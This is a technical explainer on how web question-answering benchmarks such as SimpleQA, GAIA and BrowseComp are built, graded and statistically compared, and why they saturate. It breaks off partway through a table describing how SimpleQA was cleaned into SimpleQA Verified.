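# Why web question-answering benchmarks stop separating AI models, and how harder successors are designed

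## How web question-answering benchmarks are built and scored

A web question-answering benchmark is a fixed list of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question has a known answer, usually a name, a date or a number, which a patient person could find on public web pages or work out from them. A system's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. The systems are large language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how many facts a model retained from training and how well it finds the facts it lacks. A benchmark helps compare systems only while some fail questions that others answer correctly. Several prominent benchmarks stopped meeting that condition within a few years of publication.

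The questions vary widely in difficulty. SimpleQA, a benchmark that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, includes the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is a single name, Michio Sugeno, and anyone can find it by opening a page that lists the award's recipients.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) describes the GAIA set of tasks for AI assistants. One question from its hardest level, Level 3, starts from NASA's Astronomy Picture of the Day for January 21, 2006, which shows two astronauts, one looking much smaller than the other. The solver has to identify the smaller astronaut, look up which NASA astronaut group he belonged to, list the group's members, and find how long each had spent in space as of August 2023. The answer, "White; 5876", gives the surname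 and total minutes of the member who had spent the least time in space, excluding anyone who never flew. Each step depends on the one before, so a solver who misidentifies the astronaut gets everything after that wrong too.

### Items, reference answers and graders

An item is one question together with its reference answer, which the builders treat as correct. Writing an item is slow because the question must have only one right answer, and that answer must not change. Wei and colleagues told their question writers not to ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right. The writer had to ask which city or which company. A question about a character's partner in a television series had to name the season. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and the question was kept only if the two answers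 agreed. For GAIA, Mialon and colleagues had two extra people check each question. Only 68% of the questions passed as written, and the rest needed repair or removal. The team estimated that each question took about two hours of human time in total.

A grader is the procedure that compares a system's response with the reference answer. The simplest grader is exact match, which checks whether the two strings are identical. It takes almost no computation and gives the same verdict every time, but it rejects correct answers that are worded differently. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives the example of a model that responds with "the FBI" or "F.B.I." when the reference answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation." *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) compared string matching with human judgments of several models' answers and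 found that string matching severely underestimated the models' accuracy, mostly because they had worded correct answers differently from the reference.

GAIA handles this by controlling the form of the answer. Its instructions tell the system to finish with a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, and to leave out articles, abbreviations and units unless the question calls for them. A program then applies what the paper calls quasi exact match, which tolerates small differences depending on the type of answer. Some tolerance is necessary because even the reference answers can break the formatting rules. The astronaut question, for example, asks for commas as thousands separators, but the reference answer printed in the paper has none.

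SimpleQA and most later benchmarks instead give the question, the response and the reference answer to a second language model, called a judge, which compares the two answers. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search the web, instructs its judge to extract the final answer, accept abbreviations and aliases, reject partly correct answers, and not try to solve the problem itself. Mialon and colleagues argued earlier that a judge has to be stronger than the system it grades, so no judge is available for the newest and best systems. This is a serious problem for grading essays or mathematical proofs, but much less serious here, because the benchmark's builders have already found the answer and the judge only has to check whether two phrases name the same thing.

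SimpleQA's judge grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names both Weghorst and Virgil van Dijk counts as incorrect, since hedging between two names contradicts the reference answer. "I don't know" counts as not attempted. This third grade lets a reader distinguish a model that guesses from one that abstains, which isn't possible from the percentage of correct answers alone.

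Judges make mistakes, and published estimates of their error rates vary widely. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that its judge was about 92% accurate on short answers. The two studies used different judges, prompts and questions, so neither figure transfers to another benchmark. But an error rate of 8% could easily hide a gap of one or two points between systems, so some builders use several judges. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), which tests what models know about early literacy, uses the majority verdict of three models from three different companies.

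### Label errors

Even after careful checking, some questions have label errors, meaning that the reference answer is wrong, outdated or not the only correct one. To estimate the rate in SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of its questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. They read all 56 and found that the grader was at fault in 15 cases and the third person in 13, through incomplete answers or misread sources. The other 28 were due to defects in the questions or their reference answers, which gave the published estimate of about 3%. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that did not specify whether a distance between cities meant driving or flying. One had two right answers, because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

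If 3% of the reference answers are faulty, a perfect system would score around 97%. The real error rate may be somewhat higher than the estimate, because a third person can expose an error only by disagreeing with the reference answer, and three people who read the same mistaken page will agree. Wikipedia was among the sources for roughly 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, although the builders required support from two different websites.

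Errors also pass from one dataset to the next because later builders treat the original answers as settled, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes. Model responses can reveal faulty items. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* reports finding gaps in its answer key when many models kept giving the same valid synonym, which the key lacked. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task is more often broken than hard. A broken item and a very hard one produce the same scores, which is a problem for anyone building a difficult benchmark.

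### Runs with and without search

Researchers can test a model on the same questions with and without web search. In a closed-book run, the model has no tools and must answer from what it retained in training. A closed-book run on SimpleQA measures memory. On a benchmark meant to test searching, it serves as a control, because any question the model answers without tools did not require a search.

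Closed-book scores depend partly on the prompt and the reasoning settings. The closed-book prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* tells models to make their best guess when unsure, which should produce more correct answers than a prompt that invites them to abstain. *LiveBrowseComp* also switched off step-by-step reasoning for DeepSeek V4 but set it to high for Seed 2.0, so a difference between their closed-book scores may reflect these settings as well as the models' stored knowledge.

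In the simplest kind of run with search, a program sends a query to a search engine or document store, pastes the results into the model's input and prompts it for an answer. A search agent is a language model that issues searches, opens pages and chooses its next step until it answers. According to the survey *Deep Research* (2025), by Shi, Chen and colleagues, conventional retrieval follows a fixed sequence, while an agent can plan over many steps and correct its course based on what it reads. On the astronaut question, an agent that failed to find a crew member's flight time on one site could rephrase the query or try another site.

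A model cannot open a web page unaided. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the tools and prompts, limits the number of steps, and manages the text that accumulates. The harness in *LiveBrowseComp* provides a search tool that returns up to ten results, a tool that opens pages, and a place to run code. It allows 250 steps and 256,000 tokens of accumulated text (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a model reaches either limit, the harness prompts it to answer with what it has found. Many commercial search agents summarize earlier steps to make room for more. *LiveBrowseComp* omits this feature so that all models run under the same conditions, and the paper acknowledges that this may have lowered the scores.

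According to Anthropic, evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. Running models in the same harness allows a fair comparison between them. When two companies each report a score from their own harness, the difference could come from the models, the tools or a higher step limit.

### Scoring repeated attempts

A language model's output is partly random, and an agent that takes a different first step may end up on entirely different pages, so researchers often run each question several times. With k attempts per question, avg@k is the average accuracy over all attempts, and pass@k is the share of questions that the system answered correctly at least once.

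Suppose two systems each make four attempts at five questions. System A answers two of the questions correctly every time and gets the other three wrong every time. System B answers three questions correctly on two attempts each, and the remaining two on one attempt each. Both answer correctly on 8 of 20 attempts, so both have an avg@4 of 40%. The pass@4 is 40% for System A and 100% for System B.

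The gap between pass@k and avg@k widens as k grows. If each attempt at a question succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 25% and k = 4, this is about 68%. A high pass@k shows that a system can produce correct answers, but someone without the answer key would still have to pick the right one out of k candidates. A pass@4 score therefore should not be compared directly with an avg@4 score, even within a single paper. *LiveBrowseComp* reports its main results as avg@4 and many of its closed-book results as pass@4. Anthropic's guide adds a stricter measure, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

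### Why the answers are short

Builders favor short answers because they are easy to grade and hard to dispute. A company whose model scores badly could contest the grade on an essay more easily than the grade on a name such as "Michio Sugeno". *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) calls the single-answer format a deliberate and highly effective strategy for this reason, even though its own benchmark moves away from it. Mialon and colleagues compare their questions to proof-of-work puzzles in computing, which take a lot of effort to solve and almost none to check. The question writers have to remove ambiguity only once, and every later evaluation then takes little effort.

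A short-answer score does not measure how well a model handles long or open-ended work. Wei and colleagues say they do not know whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. There is reason to doubt it, since *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* documents models whose short and long answers disagree about the same facts. Research reports also have qualities that cannot be checked against a single short answer. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) grades short-answer tasks by comparison with a reference answer, but grades reports on coverage, depth, readability, adherence to instructions and the trustworthiness of citations. Experts can disagree about how well a report meets most of these criteria.

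Short-answer grading also ignores how a system reached its answer, so a lucky guess scores the same as a careful search. Mialon and colleagues did not grade the route because many routes can lead to the same answer and they saw no simple way to score them. The questions can also become unnatural, with qualifications that no ordinary user would add.

### A timeline of the main benchmarks

The oldest benchmarks in the table below began as reading tests, in which the system received documents along with each question. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, such as which 1961 commando film the Dodecanese Campaign inspired (*The Guns of Navarone*). Researchers later put the same questions to language models without the documents. OpenAI published BrowseComp in 2025 to test agents that browse the web. *Improving and Evaluating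 Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) describes BrowseComp's questions as challenging to solve, with short answers that are easy to verify.

Until then, the form of the answer had hardly changed, but finding it took many more steps. Two of the 2026 benchmarks require more than one string. DeepSearchQA often requires a complete list, and the tasks in *DEEPWEB-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) require a whole table of figures. This selection is not exhaustive. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026), for example, adds 400 English and 400 Chinese questions that AI agents wrote from live web pages.

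| Year | Benchmark | What the solver must find | Number of items | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | TriviaQA | A trivia fact | 95,956 | A name, phrase or number |
| 2019 | Natural Questions | The answer to a query that someone typed into Google | About 323,000 | A short phrase or a passage from Wikipedia |
| 2023 | GAIA | A fact that usually takes several steps and tools, sometimes starting from an attached file | 466 | A few words, a number or a short list |
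| 2024 | SimpleQA | One fact | 4,326 | A name, date, number or place |
| 2025 | BrowseComp | Something obscure that fits a set of clues | 1,266 | One short string |
| January 2026 | DeepSearchQA | Everything that meets a set of conditions, or one obscure fact | 900 | A complete list or a single answer |
| May 2026 | LiveBrowseComp | A fact that depends on information from the 90 days before construction | 335 | One short string |
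| May 2026 | DeepWeb-Bench | Figures for eight companies or other entities on eight questions each | 100 tasks with 6,400 cells | A table of 64 cells, each with a value, a range or "not available" |

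## What it means for a benchmark to stop separating models

A benchmark's discriminative power is its ability to show reliable differences between the systems being compared. It depends on how many questions some systems get right and others get wrong. A question that every system gets right, or that every system gets wrong, does not help rank them because it adds the same amount to every score.

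### What a single item contributes

An item separates two systems when one answers it correctly and the other does not. Ten systems form 45 pairs. An item that five of them answer correctly separates 5 × 5 = 25 pairs, an item that nine answer correctly separates 9, and an item that all ten answer correctly separates none. In general, if a share p of m systems answers an item correctly, the item separates m²p(1 − p) pairs. The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of the results across systems when a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It is zero when p is 0 or 1, and it peaks at 0.25 when half the systems succeed.

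SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for coding agents to fix, shows how few items can separate the best systems. Its maintainers publish each submission's result on every task, and *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes these records. The ten best submissions all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164, about a third, separated any of them. Across all 134 submissions, 94% of the tasks separated at least one pair. The top two submissions each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other failed, so 7% of the tasks separated them.

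Discriminative power therefore depends on which systems are compared as well as on the questions. Liu and colleagues found that the tasks that no longer separate the top ten still separate the whole field of 2023–2025 submissions, and on average do so more sharply than the other 164 tasks. Deleting them does not help distinguish the leaders. When the team rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that still separated the top twenty, the spread of scores more than doubled, from 8.8 to 18.7 percentage points, but there was still no statistically significant difference between any two neighbors on the leaderboard. The deleted tasks had contributed nothing to the differences between the leaders, so removing them widened the score gaps without adding evidence.

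The choice of systems also explains why a benchmark can seem to separate models well by one measure and poorly by another. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rated 158 benchmarks using the scores developers had reported for 117 models. SimpleQA and BrowseComp ranked third and fourth overall. On each, about 93% of model pairs differed by more than 2% of the full range of scores. But that range runs from weak models to strong ones, and the 2% threshold ignores the number of questions, so the result does not show that either benchmark separates the best five systems. HumanEval, a coding benchmark the study lists as saturated, scores 100% on this measure, based on only four models.

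### Saturation and stagnation

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point at which a benchmark can no longer reliably distinguish between the top-performing models. In a saturated benchmark, the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score attainable. If their scores are indistinguishable but well below that limit, the benchmark has stagnated.

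The difference matters because a stagnated benchmark can start separating models again. Too few points remain on a saturated benchmark for any model to pull far ahead, but a better system could still do so on a stagnated one. Akhtar and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks began separating models again when developers introduced models that reason step by step or use tools.

One example of stagnation is LiveBench, a general benchmark whose builders regularly replace questions to limit contamination. Its top five models scored about 79%, within 1.09 points of each other. More recently, *CWE-bench* (2026) tested AI agents on defensive security tasks and fitted a statistical model that places agents and tasks on a single scale of ability and difficulty. The uncertainty intervals of the four leading agents (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder) overlap. This does not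 prove that the agents are equal, but they are clearly close together. Many tasks are still difficult for them, as the model predicts that even the strongest agent would solve 66 of the 250 tasks less than half the time.

A benchmark can still separate models after they pass human level. The annotators in *LiveBrowseComp* solved about 30% of the BrowseComp questions they attempted, using only web search and spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The eleven models in that paper scored between 51.4% and 77.3%, and the benchmark still separated many of them. Akhtar and colleagues leave human baselines out of their definition for this reason, and because such baselines are often missing or inconsistently measured.

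A plateau also does not show that the systems have mastered the task. If a fifth of a benchmark's reference answers were wrong, scores clustered at 79% would be close to the limit, and what looked like stagnation would be saturation. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two are often hard to tell apart because builders rarely have good estimates of the highest attainable score. They cite OpenAI's finding that many frequently failed tasks in SWE-bench Verified had tests that rejected working solutions. Liu and colleagues argue that defects are not the main reason the leading agents' results coincide. Before any of these agents existed, human annotators estimated how long each task would take. Of the 285 tasks that all ten leaders solved, they rated 49% at under 15 minutes, compared with 14% of the 51 that all ten failed. Real differences in difficulty would produce that pattern, although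 some of the 51 could still be broken.

### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how close the top scores are with a number between 0 and 1, which they call the saturation index. They calculate it using only the number of questions and the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked systems.

It begins with the standard error, which estimates how much a score would vary by chance. For a system that answers a share s of n questions correctly, the usual formula is

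SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n ).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) justifies it by treating the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool that the builders could have asked. The product s(1 − s) has the same form as the variance of a single item, but here s is the share of questions that one system answers correctly.

Akhtar and colleagues replace n in the formula with an effective size, n^α, where α is between 0 and 1. They normally set α to 0.5, which makes the effective size the square root of the number of questions. Their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and without this adjustment the largest would have had almost no measured uncertainty.

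The next step divides the gap between the first and fifth systems by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1 − s₁)/n^α + s₅(1 − s₅)/n^α ).

The index is then S = exp(−R²). If the first and fifth systems have equal scores, R is 0 and S is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an S of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. The paper calls values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation and values of 0.9 or more very high.

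BrowseComp is a useful example because *LiveBrowseComp* also reports scores for eleven models on its 1,266 questions, all run with the same harness. Seed 2.0 came first with 77.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro fifth with 67.0%. With α = 0.5, the effective size is √1,266, or about 35.6. The standard error of the gap between their scores is √(0.1755/35.6 + 0.2211/35.6), or about 10.6 percentage points. The gap is 10.3 points, so R ≈ 0.98 and S ≈ 0.39, which the paper would class as moderate saturation. The table repeats the calculation with α = 1, which uses the full number of questions, and for an invented pair of scores near the top of the scale.

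| First and fifth scores | α | Effective size | Standard error of the gap | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77.3% and 67.0% (BrowseComp) | 0.5 | 35.6 | 10.6 points | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 77.3% and 67.0% (BrowseComp) | 1 | 1,266 | 1.8 points | 5.8 | Near 0 |
| 92.5% and 91.0% (invented) | 0.5 | 35.6 | 6.5 points | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 92.5% and 91.0% (invented) | 1 | 1,266 | 1.1 points | 1.4 | 0.15 |

The choice of α determines the result in both cases. With α = 0.5, the formula treats BrowseComp as if it had 36 questions. A gap must then exceed about 21 points to be statistically reliable at the usual 95% level, so the first and fifth systems count as indistinguishable. With α = 1, the threshold is about 3.5 points, and the two systems are clearly different. The same change in α moves the invented pair from very high saturation to low.

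Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity on their own data. Changing α from 0.5 to 1 mostly preserved the order of the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them kept the same label. The index is therefore better suited to ranking benchmarks by saturation than to deciding whether a particular one is saturated. LiveBench is one of the more robust cases, since setting α to 1 lowers its index only from 0.99 to about 0.70.

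There is a case for using a larger error than the textbook formula gives, because leaderboards often mix scores from different harnesses, and adding questions does not remove that variation. In the SWE-bench records, Liu and colleagues found five cases in which teams had submitted the same model with the same named harness more than once. The scores within each case typically differed by 5.4 points. The argument is weaker for the BrowseComp scores above, which all come from one harness.

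The gap between first and fifth place is the widest of the ten gaps among five systems, so chance alone tends to make it large. If the five systems were equally good and their errors were independent, this gap would average about 1.6 standard errors. With α = 1, a gap of that size gives an index of only 0.07, which would wrongly suggest that the benchmark was separating the systems. Setting α to 1 would therefore require new boundaries for the labels.

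The index also cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the highest attainable one. A 1.5-point gap gives an index of 0.95 when the scores are 92.5% and 91.0%, and 0.98 when they are 50.0% and 48.5%. A reader has to look at the scores themselves to see how much of the benchmark remains unsolved.

### Why comparing answers item by item is more sensitive

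The index uses only total scores, which are often all that a leaderboard publishes. When two systems have answered the same questions, their totals leave out useful information. Hard questions tend to lower both scores and easy ones to raise both, and this shared variation has no bearing on which system is better. A paired comparison removes it by taking the difference between the two systems' scores on each question. Miller shows that this reduces the variance of the gap by twice the covariance of the two systems' scores, so pairing helps most when the systems tend to miss the same questions.

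In the invented pair, 92.5% of 1,266 questions is 1,171 correct answers and 91.0% is 1,152, a lead of 19. If the two systems' mistakes were unrelated, one would be right and the other wrong on about 192 questions, and a lead of 19 could easily be luck. But leading systems often fail on the same questions, so they may disagree less. By the usual approximation, which Liu and colleagues also use, a lead is reliable when it exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the number of disagreements. A lead of 19 is therefore reliable if the systems disagree on no more than 93 questions. The totals are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only totals gives the same result for both.

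Repeated attempts make the comparison even more sensitive because they average out the randomness in each system's answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) measured both effects across many benchmarks. On HumanEval's 164 questions, an ordinary comparison of two models with scores near 50% can detect a gap of about 11 points. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang found that averaging helps so much because the randomness in models' answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does.

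Pairing results by task does not help when two models perform almost equally well. Liu and colleagues ran a paired test on the top thirty submissions to SWE-bench Verified, comparing each with the next in the ranking, and the test separated none of the 29 pairs. The median difference in score was one task, although in the median pair 61 tasks were solved by only one of the two submissions. On a larger SWE-bench test set with 2,294 tasks, where scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighboring pairs.

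Comparing many systems at once also raises the risk of finding a difference where none exists. Five systems form ten pairs, and if each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about their ranking need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. When Liu and colleagues applied such a correction to the 435 possible pairs in the SWE-bench top thirty, the number of separable pairs fell from 194 to 41.

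*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A small lead on a leaderboard may therefore have no statistical support, even when the benchmark could have provided it.

### What a study of 60 benchmarks found

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index, with α = 0.5, to 60 text-based benchmarks. They took most of these from developers' reports and kept only benchmarks with usable leaderboards. The sample included SimpleQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but not GAIA or BrowseComp. The index was high or very high for 29 of the 60, and very high for 14. These counts are rough because the labels often change with α, but the general pattern of closely packed scores at the top is hard to dismiss.

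Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, though this simple trend was not statistically significant. Saturation was high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks released in the previous 24 months and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The paper emphasizes a regression that considered several properties together, in which age and the number of questions had the most consistent associations with saturation. The sample may understate the effect of age, because the study selected benchmarks still in use and, as Zhu and colleagues observed, developers tend to stop reporting saturated ones.

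Larger benchmarks had lower saturation, but this follows partly from the formula. More questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index even when the scores stay the same. A benchmark with 500 questions and an index of 0.78 would have an index of about 0.45 if it had 5,000 questions and identical scores. Larger benchmarks do measure small differences more precisely, but the association is not independent evidence that adding questions keeps the top systems apart.

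Many benchmark builders keep their test questions private so that models cannot learn the answers in training. The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The result gives little reason to stop keeping questions private, but it counts against relying on privacy alone.

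Benchmarks written or curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still separated leading models after years of use. Age complicates this result, because the crowdsourced benchmarks were significantly older on average (p = 0.0017). The abstract presents expert curation as a cause of resilience, but the detailed results section states only that it may help. The benefit may also come from experts writing harder questions, in which case benchmark builders could get it by making questions harder in other ways.

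Age also explains much of the apparent advantage of multilingual benchmarks, which averaged 33 months old, compared with 49 for English-only ones. Benchmarks with documented defects were more saturated than those without, but they were also about 20 months older, so researchers have had longer to find their defects. Neither citation counts (p = 0.12) nor the use of question templates (p = 0.10) had a significant association with saturation once the analysis controlled for age. Benchmarks that require a written answer saturated about as often as those with multiple-choice or other fixed options, so the short free-form answers typical of web question answering offer no evident protection against saturation.

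### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues describe saturation as neutral in itself. If a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, scores that converge near the top may mean the leading systems can now do the task. A company that needs a system to look up simple facts could then choose among them on price or speed. Zhu and colleagues suggest still using saturated benchmarks as basic sanity checks that a new model should pass before anyone tests it on harder material.

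When models score about equally well on a benchmark, the scores alone do not show that they have all mastered the ability it tests. The benchmark may be too small to detect real differences, or its questions may cover too little of that ability. Models with nearly identical totals can still differ in how they handle unfamiliar questions or in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. In web question answering, a high score also does not show whether a model found the answers or already knew them.

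## One fact on one page: SimpleQA with and without search

SimpleQA is the clearest example of a benchmark that is hard for a model working from memory but easy for one that can search. When OpenAI published it in 2024, the best model in the launch results answered 42.7% of the questions correctly without search. Within a year, models with search reached about 97%, which is roughly the highest score possible given the errors in the answer key.

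### How OpenAI made the questions hard

Two people had to agree on every answer in SimpleQA, and the answer could not change over time. Wei and colleagues did not let question writers meet the second rule by adding "as of 2023" to a question, because they thought this would make the dataset look contrived. The writers had to find facts that were already fixed, such as the date on which Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified Gold (October 23, 2018). About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people.

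A separate rule made the questions difficult. For each new question, the writer graded answers from four OpenAI models. If all four were correct, the writer had to drop the question and start again. For most of the project, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, the team replaced one with the weaker GPT-3.5, which allowed slightly easier questions and made the benchmark more useful for small models.

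A question could pass if only one of the four GPT-4 versions got it wrong, so the final set mixes questions that these models usually answered correctly with questions that they never did. The rule also selected only for facts that were hard to recall and did not require them to be hard to find.

### The launch scores and the cost of guessing

The launch results show why SimpleQA grades unattempted questions separately. The figures in the table are percentages of the 4,326 questions, except in the last two columns, which combine the grades in different ways.

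| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 35.0 | 35.0 | −7.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 | −81.9 |

GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it attempted nearly all of them, while Claude declined about a third. Claude got 44% of the questions it attempted right, and GPT-4o got 39%. Which model did better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

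The F-score is the paper's attempt at a single number. It is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of all questions that the model answered correctly and the share of attempted questions that it answered correctly. If a model attempts A of N questions and gets C right, this works out to

F = 2C / (N + A).

The formula penalizes wrong answers only lightly. If a model attempts one more question with a probability q of being right, C rises by q on average and A rises by 1, which raises the F-score whenever q is greater than F/2. A model with an F-score of 40% gains by guessing whenever it has more than a 20% chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the F-score can reward guessing and suggest subtracting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. The last column of the table uses a penalty of one point, which moves Claude 3.5 Sonnet well ahead of GPT-4o. With a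 penalty of nine points, a model must be right on more than 90% of its attempts to score above zero, and none of the launch models came close.

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* notes that the two o1 models, which reason at length before responding, declined to answer more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It suggests that they may use the extra reasoning to recognize when they do not know.

### Why search removes the difficulty

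A SimpleQA question usually contains the words a person would type into a search engine. One asks on which US television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted. A model that has never encountered the fact can still search for the series by name, and the answer, KVOS-TV, is likely to be on the first relevant page. Two websites had to support each answer, which guaranteed that such a page existed. Wikipedia, one of the most accessible sites on the web, was a source for about four in five questions, so a search agent can usually start there.

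Few SimpleQA questions require more than finding one fact on one page. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify the 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, their cleaned version of the benchmark. The model labeled 7.3% as needing several steps and 3.7% as needing some reasoning. One multi-step question asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry, which requires finding two birth dates and subtracting.

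The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that, with tools, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus scored 96.8% on SimpleQA and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 97.1%. The third person who checked a sample of the questions for Wei and colleagues scored 94.4% with the automatic grader. The comparison is loose because the models were tested with a different setup and grader, but they did at least as well as a careful person with a browser.

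These scores leave almost no room to measure improvement. The estimate that 3% of labels are wrong has a sampling error of about one percentage point in either direction, so the highest attainable score is probably between 96% and 98%. Both DeepSeek models are already in that range. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp missed about 125 questions, and a 3% error rate implies about 130 defective ones. The missed questions need not be the defective ones, since a model gets credit for repeating a mistake in the answer key. At this level, a higher score could mean either better searching or closer agreement with those mistakes.

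The two models' scores differ by about 13 questions, which is well within chance. DeepSeek designed V3.2-Exp to test a more efficient architecture and trained it to match its predecessor as closely as possible, so the small gap alone would not show that SimpleQA is saturated. The stronger evidence is that both scores are close to the limit. In the same table, the two models scored only 38.5% and 40.1% on BrowseComp, so they were still far from mastering web search in general.

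### Whether to compare search products with a memory test

DeepSeek lists SimpleQA under "Agentic Tool Use", next to BrowseComp. In 2025, several companies that sell search services to AI developers also advertised self-measured SimpleQA scores of about 90% to 93%. Haas and colleagues object to this kind of use. They found that models with tools scored nearly perfectly on their cleaned version of SimpleQA, and conclude that it should serve only to measure what a model remembers.

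SimpleQA is still worth running with search for practical reasons. The questions are public and quick to run and grade, and because there are more than 4,000 of them, the score varies little from run to run. People also look up single facts with search products, and a product that gets 80% on questions this simple has a fault that its developers need to find. If a developer changes only the search service, a large difference in score must come from the service.

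The trouble is that the model's memory hides much of what the search service does. Suppose a model can answer a share m of the questions from memory, and the search service supplies the answer to a share r of the rest. If the model never abandons a correct memory for a wrong search result, its score is

m + (1 − m)r.

If one search service finds 90% of the facts a model doesn't remember and another finds 95%, a model that remembers 40% of the answers will score 94% with the first and 97% with the second. The five-point difference between the services shrinks to three points in the scores. A model that remembers 94% of the answers will score 99.4% and 99.7%. On 1,000 questions, that is a difference of three answers, fewer than the likely number of label errors. The better a model's memory, the less its score depends on the search service, and models' memories have improved quickly. Developers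 can avoid this problem by counting only the questions that the model misses without tools, instead of relying on a single headline score.

Mixing runs with and without search also makes rankings misleading. LLM Stats, a website that collects published scores, ranks 44 models on SimpleQA using scores reported by their developers, and puts DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first with 0.971. The average is 0.378, close to what GPT-4o scored from memory in 2024, which suggests that most of the other entries are closed-book scores. DeepSeek's model differs mainly in that it could look up the answers, but a reader could easily conclude that it remembers far more than its rivals.

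Haas and colleagues have the stronger argument when the goal is to rank products. SimpleQA with search is still a reasonable test for finding broken products, but a lead of a point or two near the top does not show that one product searches better than another. Evaluators have started to build tests for that comparison. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* lists a Web Search Index, published in October 2026, for evaluating search on real work.

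### SimpleQA Verified: cleaning up the memory test

Without tools, models still had plenty of room to improve on SimpleQA in 2025, but the benchmark had other defects, including many near-duplicate questions. Haas and colleagues at Google counted 119 about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, probably because a question writer found that GPT-4 failed this kind of question and kept writing more. Recalling these dates can add up to 2.7 points to a model's score.

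The team reduced the 4,326 questions to 1,000 in steps. After each step, they recorded the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the strongest model on the benchmark.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
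| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct non-numeric questions with conflicting sources | 1,117 | 56.1 |
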